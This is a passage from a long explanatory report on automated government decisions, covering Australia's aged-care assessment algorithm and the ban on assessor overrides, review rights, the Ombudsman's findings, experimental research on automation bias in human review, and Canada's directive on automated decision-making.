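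Experts disagree about such estimates, and each of the 11 tools adds its own errors. The article also warns that the program may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs, and so systematically give people less than an expert would. That is plausible, but only studies of what happened to people afterwards could show how large the gap is.

A wrong priority category can do as much harm as a wrong level. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes people in their nineties facing a year's wait, and a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait. Long waits began before the tool was introduced, though. According to the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the television programme Four Corners found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25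 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. People also wait for the assessment interview, and in October 2025 about 113,150 were waiting, for an average of 53.5 days.

### Why the assessor has no override

The *Aged Care Act 2024* gives these decisions to the System Governor, the head of the health department. Parliament amended the Act in 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), but the provisions described here come from the original text. The System Governor must set a person's level "in accordance with any criteria, methods or procedures" in rules made under the Act, and may arrange for a computer program to do this, assign priority categories and decide who gets the next available place. The Act treats the program's output as the System Governor's own decision, which avoids the problem in *Pintarich*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated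 administration actions* (2025) lists all these decisions as automated.

Assessors report the result for each item in the questionnaire. Under the Act they must also recommend a priority category and explain how the person meets its criteria. The Act therefore gives them slightly more influence over how long a person waits than over how much funding the person receives. In practice an algorithm also determines the category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

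The government chose to ban overrides. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* traces the ban to the 2024–25 budget and reports that officials admitted to a Senate hearing that the department had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that the department also never trialled the algorithm before the launch, and that it removed an existing override function without asking care providers or consumer advocates. The petition's organiser writes that released emails show officials warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no override.

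The department's defence is that money for aged care is limited and that standardised decisions share it consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because assessors work for contracted organisations, some will be more generous than others, and families will pressure them during home visits. The minister controls how many places are available each year, so a generous assessor in one town can lengthen the wait in another. These problems justify controls on overrides, such as requiring written reasons or a second signature, but they don't justify a ban.

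Officials have also argued that when the result is wrong, the assessor probably entered something wrong. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point". Even if the department is right about the cause, the assessor has met the applicant and is most likely to notice that a level looks odd.

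The arrangement resembles the Finnish rule that a program may finish a case once a human has exercised any judgement it needs. But a Finnish official could decide that someone's circumstances were exceptional, while the Australian assessor can only answer the questions in the tool. If an applicant's main difficulty falls outside those questions, nobody can take it into account.

### How a person asks for a review

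The department must send a written notice of a funding level within 14 days. The notice must state the level, when it takes effect and how to apply for reconsideration, the Act's term for internal review. It doesn't have to include reasons, although notices about eligibility and priority do. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law* says that the assessor recommends the classification in a report to a delegate, an official with the power to decide. A reader could easily think that a person had chosen her level.

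She has 28 days from the notice to ask for a review, according to the official form on My Aged Care, the government's aged-care website. She can ask herself or through a supporter whom the department has registered. The form requires a written request that explains why she wants a review, which is hard to do well when the department has given no reasons for the level.

The reviewer is an official who took no part in the original decision. That rule normally stops officials from judging their own work, but it adds little when no official judged the level. The reviewer can confirm, change or replace the decision, and has 90 days to do so, not counting time spent waiting for information the department has requested from the applicant. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the Act treats the decision as confirmed and the person can go to the tribunal, a protection that British claimants waiting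 for a mandatory reconsideration do not have.

People entering nursing homes get a better review because the department must arrange a new assessment before the reviewer decides. The Act does not require this for home care. In home care cases, the reviewer must consider the existing report and may never discover that the assessor recorded something wrongly unless the applicant knows which answer to dispute.

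A new level normally applies from the day of the review decision, unless the reviewer names another date. When the department corrects a level without a formal review, the change applies from the original date. Backdating helps less here than in a dispute about a cash benefit, because missed care, such as help with showering, cannot be provided retroactively.

If the reviewer confirms the level, the applicant can appeal to the tribunal for merits review, but she can't go there first. She could instead apply for a new assessment whenever she thinks another level is right, subject to any conditions in the rules, but the same program would process the new answers.

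### What a reviewer or the tribunal can change

Suppose Joan, who is 86, gets level 3, but her daughter is sure Joan needs at least level 5. What a review can do for Joan depends on why the level is too low.

| What went wrong | Can a review correct it? |
|---|---|
| The assessor recorded that Joan showers alone, but she needs help | Yes, by correcting the answer and working out the level again |
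| The program misapplied the rules, for example by ignoring an answer | Yes |
| Joan has become frailer since the interview | More likely through a new assessment |
| The answers are right and the program followed the rules, but level 3 leaves her unsafe | Probably not |

The last row shows the case an override is meant for. Under the Act, a reviewer's replacement decision counts as made under the same provision as the original, so the reviewer has to follow the same criteria, methods and procedures. The tribunal is in the same position, since its ordinary job is to make the decision that the law required of the agency, and it can't change that law.

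The department can separately replace a program's decision, but only if it is satisfied that the decision is "not correct". The tribunals' usual test also includes the word "preferable", for cases where the law allows several answers, but parliament mentioned only correctness here. The department must report each year how many of the program's decisions it has replaced and what kinds had been wrong. This is a useful safeguard, but on this reading the count would leave out everyone in Joan's position.

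Joan's lawyer could reply that the Act also requires the department to change a level that is "for any other reason, incorrect", and that a level that leaves an 86-year-old unsafe is incorrect. I doubt this would work, because it is hard to call a level legally incorrect when the rules require it.

A better reply is that a reviewer or tribunal member must follow the rules, not the software, and so could disregard any weighting or cut-off in the program that the rules don't prescribe. How much this would help depends on how much of the algorithm is in the rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final draft of the new Aged Care Rules* (2025) includes a section on the assessment tools that assessors must use. But the department didn't publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, so for the first eleven months an applicant could hardly have compared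 the algorithm with the rules.

Joan could also ask a court to hold the rules invalid, but this looks difficult because the Act expressly allows the rules to prescribe methods that the System Governor must follow. The tribunal's president may be more help to people in her position. Since the Robodebt reforms, the president has had to tell ministers about systemic problems, which would include a series of cases in which correct answers led to unsafe levels.

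A tribunal member or judge could still read the Act more generously. Dutch judges held for eight years that the childcare legislation left them no choice about full repayment, and then decided that it did leave them a choice. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman seems to have read the present Australian law more narrowly, since he recommended changing it.

### What the review figures show

By early June 2026, the department had reportedly received 989 requests for reconsideration, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. It had finalised 606, and 383 were pending. The outcomes published by Aged Care Guide don't account for 65 cases.

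| Outcome | Cases | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 | 22% |
| Decision confirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers decided 224 cases on the merits and changed 132 of them, or 59%. Only 22% of all finalised requests led to a change. A critic of the algorithm can cite the first figure and a defender the second, but neither is the share of levels that the program gets wrong.

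As with PIP appeals in Britain, the 59% covers only people who persisted, and their cases were probably stronger than average. Some changes might have concerned eligibility or priority instead of the level, or reflected a medical letter the assessor never had. So the 132 changes don't show that reviewers can override the algorithm, because correcting the answers would also produce such changes.

The 22% has the opposite fault, because it counts every withdrawn request as if the original decision had been right. Some people may have withdrawn because the department had already fixed the problem. Others may have given up, gone into a nursing home or died. Some of the 215 may have missed a letter asking for a document, because the Act treats a request as withdrawn if the applicant doesn't send the document within the time allowed, normally at least 28 days.

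The 102 people without standing might well include sons and daughters who sent in the form without being registered supporters. If so, the department turned them away without anyone looking at their parents' care. The department could easily add a line to the decision notice explaining how to register.

Even so, the rise in requests is large. If all 989 were made after the November launch, people were asking for reviews at about ten times the previous monthly rate. Publicity must explain some of this, as the Hindustan Times article was already reporting about 800 requests and a 50% rise in calls on the Older Persons Advocacy Network. The loss of the override probably explains some too, because an assessor who could once have fixed an odd result now has to leave the applicant to request a review, which can take 90 days.

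Few people use that process. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace continued, fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review in the first seven months. Many of the others were no doubt content with their level, but some home-care applicants have dementia or live alone, and 28 days is not long for them to write a reasoned objection.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

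In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced that he would investigate automated aged care assessments. Two human rights commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Anderson's 104-page report came out on 26 October, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's account.

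Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information didn't adequately explain how the tool turned answers into a result, and he called it a "technological black box". He welcomed the October publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Independent reproduction would be a good test for any published algorithm, and reviewers could also use it to check whether the software does only what the rules prescribe.

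He also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and access to the business rules and algorithms. The second called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The government had accepted both, at least in principle, before it launched the tool.

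Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his conclusion that officials had failed to understand important parts of the law they had drawn up, and "may still not" understand them. If the department doesn't fully understand the law, its internal reviewers can hardly know when they are free to depart from a result.

The department replied that 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, though public statements had given the impression that they covered the current model. Trials of the questions are useful, but they don't test the formula that turns the answers into funding, or what happens when nobody may correct the result.

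He also found that the department hadn't made sure assessment providers met the quality controls in their contracts, or checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's argument about consistency, because a program that treats the same answers alike will still treat people differently if some assessors record the answers badly. Assessors' training also matters a good deal if, as the department says, wrong results start with them.

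Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". Orange City Life reports him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, and the complaints make that believable, but he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people got a wrong one.

He made ten recommendations, including an independent review of the system and a wider review of the legislation on needs assessments and the rules behind the algorithm. The most important one for individual applicants was that parliament should let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A trained assessor can explain why a result is clinically inappropriate, and a reviewer can check that explanation. "Best interests" is a looser test, since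 nearly everyone would be better off with a higher level, so a department with a limited budget has some reason to worry about it. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its own, narrower plan for complex cases.

### The override bill and the government's alternative

Political pressure had been building before the report. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return.

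In early June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not consider human oversight. That month the government also made it possible to correct errors in an assessment, which deals with the first row of Joan's table but not the last. HelloCare gave the government little credit for the change. It does seem modest, but it lets people quickly correct a wrong answer when they would otherwise need a formal review.

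Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, then introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which would give assessors back the authority to decide. The organiser of the Change.org petition writes that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it. The claim is credible because the government has a majority in the lower house but not in the Senate, although a campaigner is not an ideal source for a parliamentary vote.

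The government prefers an escalation route, which it announced in July and expects to open in January 2027. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong will be able to refer it to the department in exceptional circumstances. Anderson doubted this would be enough. One clear advantage over internal review is that the assessor starts the referral, so Joan wouldn't have to understand her notice or meet a deadline. But her case would still have to be exceptional, and it would join a queue at a department that had 383 reviews outstanding in June.

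Much also depends on what the officials who receive these referrals may do. If they can replace a result only when it is "not correct", referral will be a faster way to correct errors, and Joan's daughter will get the same reply as before. If they can replace a level that follows the rules but leaves someone unsafe, they will have a real power to override, though they will never have met the applicant. The results would be more useful if the department published how many referrals it received, how many it accepted and how long each took.

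Butler and Rae told the Ombudsman that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider his report carefully. They have also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, and its report should reach parliament in the first half of 2027. In an interim report in late November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and higher costs, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Unless the government agrees to such a change, someone in Joan's position would do best to ask for the assessor's report and check the recorded answers one by one, because a reviewer can correct those most easily.

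## What experiments show about people who check an algorithm's result

Campaigners want Australia's aged-care assessors to have the power to override the algorithm. That would help older people only if assessors noticed its bad results and left the good ones alone. They may instead accept a computer's mistake (automation bias) or reject advice that is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). They may also follow a program mainly when its result matches what they already believe about a group of people (selective adherence). Most experiments on these tendencies give someone a recommendation and ask for a decision, and hardly any include a person who has complained about the result.

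### Predictions that fit a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to separate automation bias from selective adherence. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

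That finding does not show that people check predictions carefully, because someone who accepts every confident prediction, whoever made it, would also treat human and algorithmic predictions alike. An internal reviewer who defers to a colleague's decision as readily as to a program's would look unbiased in this test and still correct very few errors.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A human check can therefore add discrimination to a system that had none. Suppose a program wrongly predicts failure for ten majority teachers and ten minority teachers. If reviewers correct six of the mistakes about majority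 teachers but only three of those about minority teachers, the wrong prediction stands for four majority teachers and seven minority teachers.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to faults in algorithms. The officials may also have guessed what the experiment was about, since the scandal was so recent. If the scandal explains the result, the effect could fade, and officials in a country without such a scandal might behave more like the citizens in the second experiment.

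### Advice that discriminates

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested professionals with money at stake. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much of it to give back.

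The researchers then trained programs to predict who would add well or repay generously. Their "generic" programs used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair program's grades, and a third saw the generic program's. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers warned the people using the generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

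The warning seems to have had little effect, since the professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. The generic program pushed their choices against women and Italians. The fair program made them less biased against men, which implies that people deciding alone had tended to favour women, but it did not reduce bias by nationality. Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and the professionals acted on their own preferences as much with a program as without one.

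One reason may be that the generic programs were more accurate. In the researchers' tests, those programs predicted repayment correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair version. A professional who cared only about the bonus had little reason to ignore the grades. Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops, where they tended to put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a program. Government reviewers also have an employer with preferences. Britain, for example, once had a target for upholding benefit decisions.

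The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommended that organisations let people record why they overrode a program, show them data on their own performance and biases, and monitor the final outcomes, since testing the program alone would miss how people use it. An internal review unit could do all of this. But the experiment measured discrimination, and a reviewer who does not discriminate may still miss a plain factual error like the insurance payment in Dana's file.

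### When people notice a mistake

Laboratory results on whether people can spot an algorithm's errors are mostly discouraging. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and others in which participants could neither identify incorrect recommendations nor improve on them. He concludes that organisations should use human monitors only in the kinds of case where they are proven to prevent harm. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers described their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds. This suggests that explaining the software to an agency's reviewers may not make them effective.

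The best evidence in favour of human checking comes from officials doing their ordinary work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score calculated from county records when they decide which calls the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the program when the score was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override its recommendation. Michigan's consultants had proposed the same approval rule for examiners who disagreed with the unemployment system. The Allegheny result suggests that such a rule does not stop every correction, though it may well stop some.

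The hotline staff had heard what the caller said and could compare it with the score. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw only the facts that the program had used, plus any it had left out for fairness. This probably explains much of the difference in results. People who have only the program's inputs must weigh them better than the program does, whereas people with another source of information only have to notice that it doesn't fit the score. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies also differ in country, task and experience, and nobody assigned the faulty scores at random.

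*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier research on working conditions, which found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase people's reliance on a program, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Internal reviewers work through large queues and seldom publish their reasons, so they often face time pressure with little accountability.

### Which reviews people consider fair

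People affected by decisions care about more than whether the reviewer finds errors. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and her colleagues studied how people would want an algorithm's decision about them to be reviewed. Participants repeatedly chose between imaginary review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, respondents rated human review with participation as the fairest process.

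Their reasons included dignity, the hope that someone would properly understand their situation, and the belief that this kind of review gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome. That last reason is understandable, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since people would also like a reviewer who granted every request. In later work, the same researchers found that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly, and that they valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the result.

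Few real systems offer everything that Lyons's participants wanted. Britain's visa reviews have no hearing, and its benefits tribunal is slow.

In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision made by an algorithm and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made them consider the procedure fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect, but with participants spread over so many combinations, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the results suggest that people value being able to object more than having an unseen official look at the file beforehand.

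Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found a different result about oversight. They asked people to rate the legitimacy of public decisions, described briefly, that varied in importance, procedure, data and errors. Having a human in the process raised perceived legitimacy, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors, and the effect was largest for weighty matters such as parole and healthcare. The two studies differed in the decisions they covered and the questions people answered, so the results don't strictly conflict. Martin and Waldman's result is more worrying for governments that rely on human oversight, because it suggests that a human presence can reassure people about a system that is often wrong.

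In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study of public policy enforcement, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile changed how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was. An agency could therefore make review look fairer by saying more about its reviewers' qualifications, which would be misleading if those reviewers lacked the power to change anything.

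Better explanations are hard to design. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that compared styles of explanation. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several of them. When each person saw only one, as someone who gets a single decision notice does, the circumstances of the case obscured any effect.

These participants also judged hypothetical decisions, so they had nothing at stake. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with people in the United States and India who had applied for public services. They needed an explanation of a refusal, but it was not enough, because some were afraid to object and others had no access to legal knowledge. The applicants also did not assume that a human reviewer would make the agency accountable. The study is closer to the Michigan claimants'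 situation than a survey about an imaginary loan, though it was not a controlled experiment.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, others stress that officials may depart from its result, and the strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful". After comparing these policies with the research, Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of them require.

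His second point is that if people can't oversee a questionable algorithm effectively, a rule that allows an agency to use it under human oversight gives it unwarranted approval. The rule also lets the agency and the software company blame a junior official when something goes wrong. Martin and Waldman's survey fits this argument, since participants found error-prone decisions more legitimate when a human was involved.

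Green would allow government algorithms and keep human reviewers, but only if the agency first justifies the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, publishes the justification and gets public approval. Australia's health department could hardly have met those conditions, because it never trialled the final version of its aged-care algorithm.

A defender of appeal rights can reply that review on request is a different activity. Green limits "human oversight" to a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm gives its result. A review officer starts with a complaint, so she has a reason to doubt that result. She may have evidence that the program did not use, and the complaint may identify the exact line that is wrong. She also handles fewer files than an official who has to approve everything. The Allegheny study supports the point about new evidence, because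 staff there resisted wrong scores when they had another source of information.

None of these experiments tests the reply directly. Gaudeul and colleagues list review of appealed decisions as a separate kind of oversight, but they studied only people who saw a recommendation before choosing. Lyons and Yurrita measured what people think of a review, not whether it corrects errors. Official success rates can't test the reply either, because the people who appeal are unusual and often bring new documents.

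A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give review officers files for which the right answer is known, some with a program's error and some without. Officers would see the file alone, the file with a complaint, or the file with a complaint and a new document. Half would see the original result and half would decide without it. The researchers would have to count correct results that officers changed as well as errors they missed, since a complaint might make officers more generous.

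There are also reasons to doubt the reply. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an earlier study by Lyons's group, analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. Most people who wanted a way to contest algorithms proposed using existing complaint and review bodies, and few asked whether these would work. Such bodies were set up to find human errors, and their staff may not recognise the errors of an opaque program. A reviewer who knows that the agency has defended a result many times may also assume that the person complaining just doesn't like it.

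Even a good review process answers only part of Green's objection. French and British law both allow fully automated decisions as long as people can ask for a human review afterwards. That right helps to justify the program's decisions about everyone, including people who never use it.

### From experimental subjects to reviewers and tribunal members

Researchers have started to compare professional groups with the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the United States Military Academy and in the general population. There seems to be no comparable study of benefit reviewers or tribunal members, so conclusions about them depend on how closely they resemble the people tested.

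Internal reviewers resemble the people in the experiments more closely than tribunal members do. Like the bankers and recruiters, they work for the organisation whose system they are checking, and they often see the same data as the program. The finding that professionals put their employer first probably applies to them too, because Robodebt's review officers also worked with the department's view of the evidence. The Dutch civil servants have the most similar job, and their good result is a reason not to assume that every reviewer is biased. But reviewers are more experienced than most laboratory subjects and have a complaint in front of them, so the failure rates in laboratory experiments shouldn't be used as estimates of theirs.

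The results apply less well to tribunal members. Members don't work for the agency, they can question the applicant, and they usually have to give reasons, all of which should make them less inclined to accept a computer's result. Stereotypes can still influence them, though, and a hearing may make an applicant's background more noticeable. No experiment described here measures the combined effect of these influences.

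For both groups, the experiments also leave out the kind of mistake that did the most damage in the cases. Subjects judged one person at a time, and the program's prediction about that person could be wrong. In Robodebt and the Dutch affair, the calculation in each file followed the agency's rule, but the rule was unlawful or far too harsh. Carney found the fault in averaging because he asked the department what legal authority it had for averaging. A test with correct and incorrect scores would not show whether a reviewer would think to ask that.

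An agency could test its own reviewers by slipping a few files with planted errors into their normal work, including some that follow a faulty instruction exactly. It would have to warn staff that this might happen and make sure that no real applicant waited longer because of it. The agency would learn more about its reviews this way than from any survey of the public.

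## Government-wide rules: Canada's directive and Australia's proposals

Few agencies in the cases so far recorded why officials overrode a program, though the researchers who tested bankers and recruiters recommended doing so. Canada has one set of rules for automated systems across its federal departments, with duties that increase with the harm a system could do. Australia has been discussing such a framework since the Robodebt Royal Commission called for one in July 2023.

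### How Canada scores a system

Canada launched its directive in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an "automated decision system" as any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement. The rules therefore apply even if an official makes the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also states. If an official approved a program's draft after five seconds, Finland's act would not cover the case, but Canada's directive would.

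Before a department starts using a system, it has to complete an online questionnaire and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Sixty-five questions measure risk and are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of those points, effects on people and the environment for 52, and the type of decision for 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department will reduce the risks, for example through audit trails or a way to challenge decisions. If the department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting percentage puts the system in one of four levels.

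Suppose a department wants a program to decide housing supplements like Dana's, and the program scores 90 risk points, or 53%. This puts it in level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the program in level II, where it may refuse people by itself. Any system with a risk score between about 87 and 99 could drop a level this way.

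The discount makes some sense, since a well-tested system with a good complaints process is safer than one without. But it allows consultation and record-keeping to replace the official who would have read Dana's file, and the department answers the questions about its own work. The instruction that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer is harder to defend. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

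Departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, and must update it when the system changes. They must also consult their lawyers from the start, which is sensible, although legal advice did not stop Robodebt.

### What each level requires

The table shows the requirements that the Government of Canada proposed for the directive's fourth review, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

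| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Final decision | Program or human | Program or human | Human | Human |
| Human override | Yes | Yes | Yes, after checking the result | Yes, after checking the result |
| Notice beforehand | General notice | General notice | Notice that points to an explanation of the system | Notice that points to an explanation of the system |
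| Explanation | Published, general | Also an individual one with any refusal | Also an individual one with any refusal | Also an individual one with any refusal |
| Outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text already reserved the final decision at levels III and IV for humans, but it did not mention a power to override the program at the lower levels. The draft added an override power at every level, which Australia's aged-care assessors lack. It also changed the rule on recourse, or ways to challenge a decision. In 2023 departments had to provide "any applicable recourse options", which adds nothing if the statute offers no appeal. The draft would require them to ensure that the options were timely, effective and easy to use. It set no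 deadline, so an agency as slow as Britain's DWP could still claim to comply.

Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. This amounts to a duty to correct systemic faults, which would apply even if nobody went to a tribunal. If officials restored ten housing supplements after insurance payments, the log would contain ten similar overrides, and the department would have to look into them.

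The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendment to 24 June 2025. The Secretariat describes the amendment only in general terms, as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, so the draft is a good guide to the direction of the revision but not to the exact wording in force. As of May 2026, the Secretariat's page on the questionnaire still described human involvement as increasing with the level and recourse as required at every level.

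A department owes an individual explanation only when a decision denies a benefit or service, or involves regulatory action. Someone whose award is too low, such as an older Australian placed one care level below the right one, has arguably not been denied anything. She may need the explanation just as much, because a mistakenly low award is harder to recognise as an error than a mistaken refusal.

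### Internal rules and visa refusals

In Canadian law, a directive is an instruction from the government to its own officials. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, explains that directives normally give outsiders no rights, and that an official who ignores one faces administrative consequences rather than a court case. Courts can examine a directive indirectly, when someone challenges a particular decision. They may intervene if the directive contradicts a statute, or if officials apply it so rigidly that they stop using their own judgement. An applicant probably couldn't overturn a refusal just by proving that the department had skipped its questionnaire.

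The Canadian visa cases support the same conclusion. After *Haghshenas*, a challenger has to find a concrete error, and in *Mehrara* the court left the software's risk indicators out of its record. If the directive covers Chinook, the draft would require departments to tell a refused applicant which main factors led to the system's output and how officers used it. That could give her some of the information she needs to show a judge a concrete error, but she can't enforce the requirement if the department doesn't comply.

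The Secretariat, which wrote the directive, also oversees compliance. The draft would have had it monitor how departments apply the rules and publish an annual summary of what they report. Internal oversight is weaker than an independent audit, but an internal rule is much easier to change than a statute, and Canada has amended the directive three times since 2019. It has also published a register of AI systems that 42 federal institutions are studying, building or using, which has more than 400 entries by Mabkhout's count. Many of these systems will never decide anything about a person, but the register gives advisers a starting point for inquiries.

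### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Ombudsman measured the aged-care system against recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, which were meant for the whole government. Recommendation 17.1 is that Australia consider legislating for a consistent framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and business rules that independent experts can examine. Recommendation 17.2 is that it consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit the technology and its fairness, bias and ease of use.

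Both recommendations only ask the government to "consider" something, so it could accept them without promising a result, and it did roughly that. It committed to considering opportunities for a framework, and the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024. The department made no proposal for the auditing body, but wrote that work on the framework would inform the government's thinking about that recommendation.

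The department accepted that, as Robodebt showed, an unlawful system can do great harm before individual complaints stop it. It therefore discussed safeguards for every stage that protect even people who never object, including risk assessments before launch, regular internal and external audits, and updates when the law changes. It also asked whether an automated step that strongly influences a final decision should need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision, for example when an official signs a recommended decision without analysing it. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar view in *SCHUFA*.

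### Three options for review

The department offered three options for review after a decision. Their differences matter most where the existing law gives no appeal, so the table assumes that Dana's housing statute provides no internal review and no appeal to a tribunal.

| Option | What Dana could use |
|---|---|
| Internal and external review by right for every automated decision | An official, then the tribunal |
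| External review by right for every automated decision | The tribunal |
| External review only where a human's decision would ordinarily have it | Only a court, on whether the refusal was lawful |

The third option treats people alike, whether an official or a program decided their case. It also avoids the incentive the other two give agencies to escape the tribunal by having an official sign the program's results. But it doesn't help people whose statute gives them no appeal. The usual argument for not giving an appeal is that an official has already considered the case, and that isn't true when a program made the decision alone.

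A direct right to the tribunal would stop people from dropping out during internal review, but it would also send the tribunal every case about a simple error, such as a missing payslip or a mistyped date. The first option is better, provided that internal review stays optional or has a firm deadline. The department didn't propose a deadline or say whether people would have to finish internal review before an appeal. It also didn't discuss whether payments should continue in the meantime, a major issue in the British case about Michael Connor. It expected to adjust any option to fit the review rights already in each statute.

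### Correcting a result without an appeal

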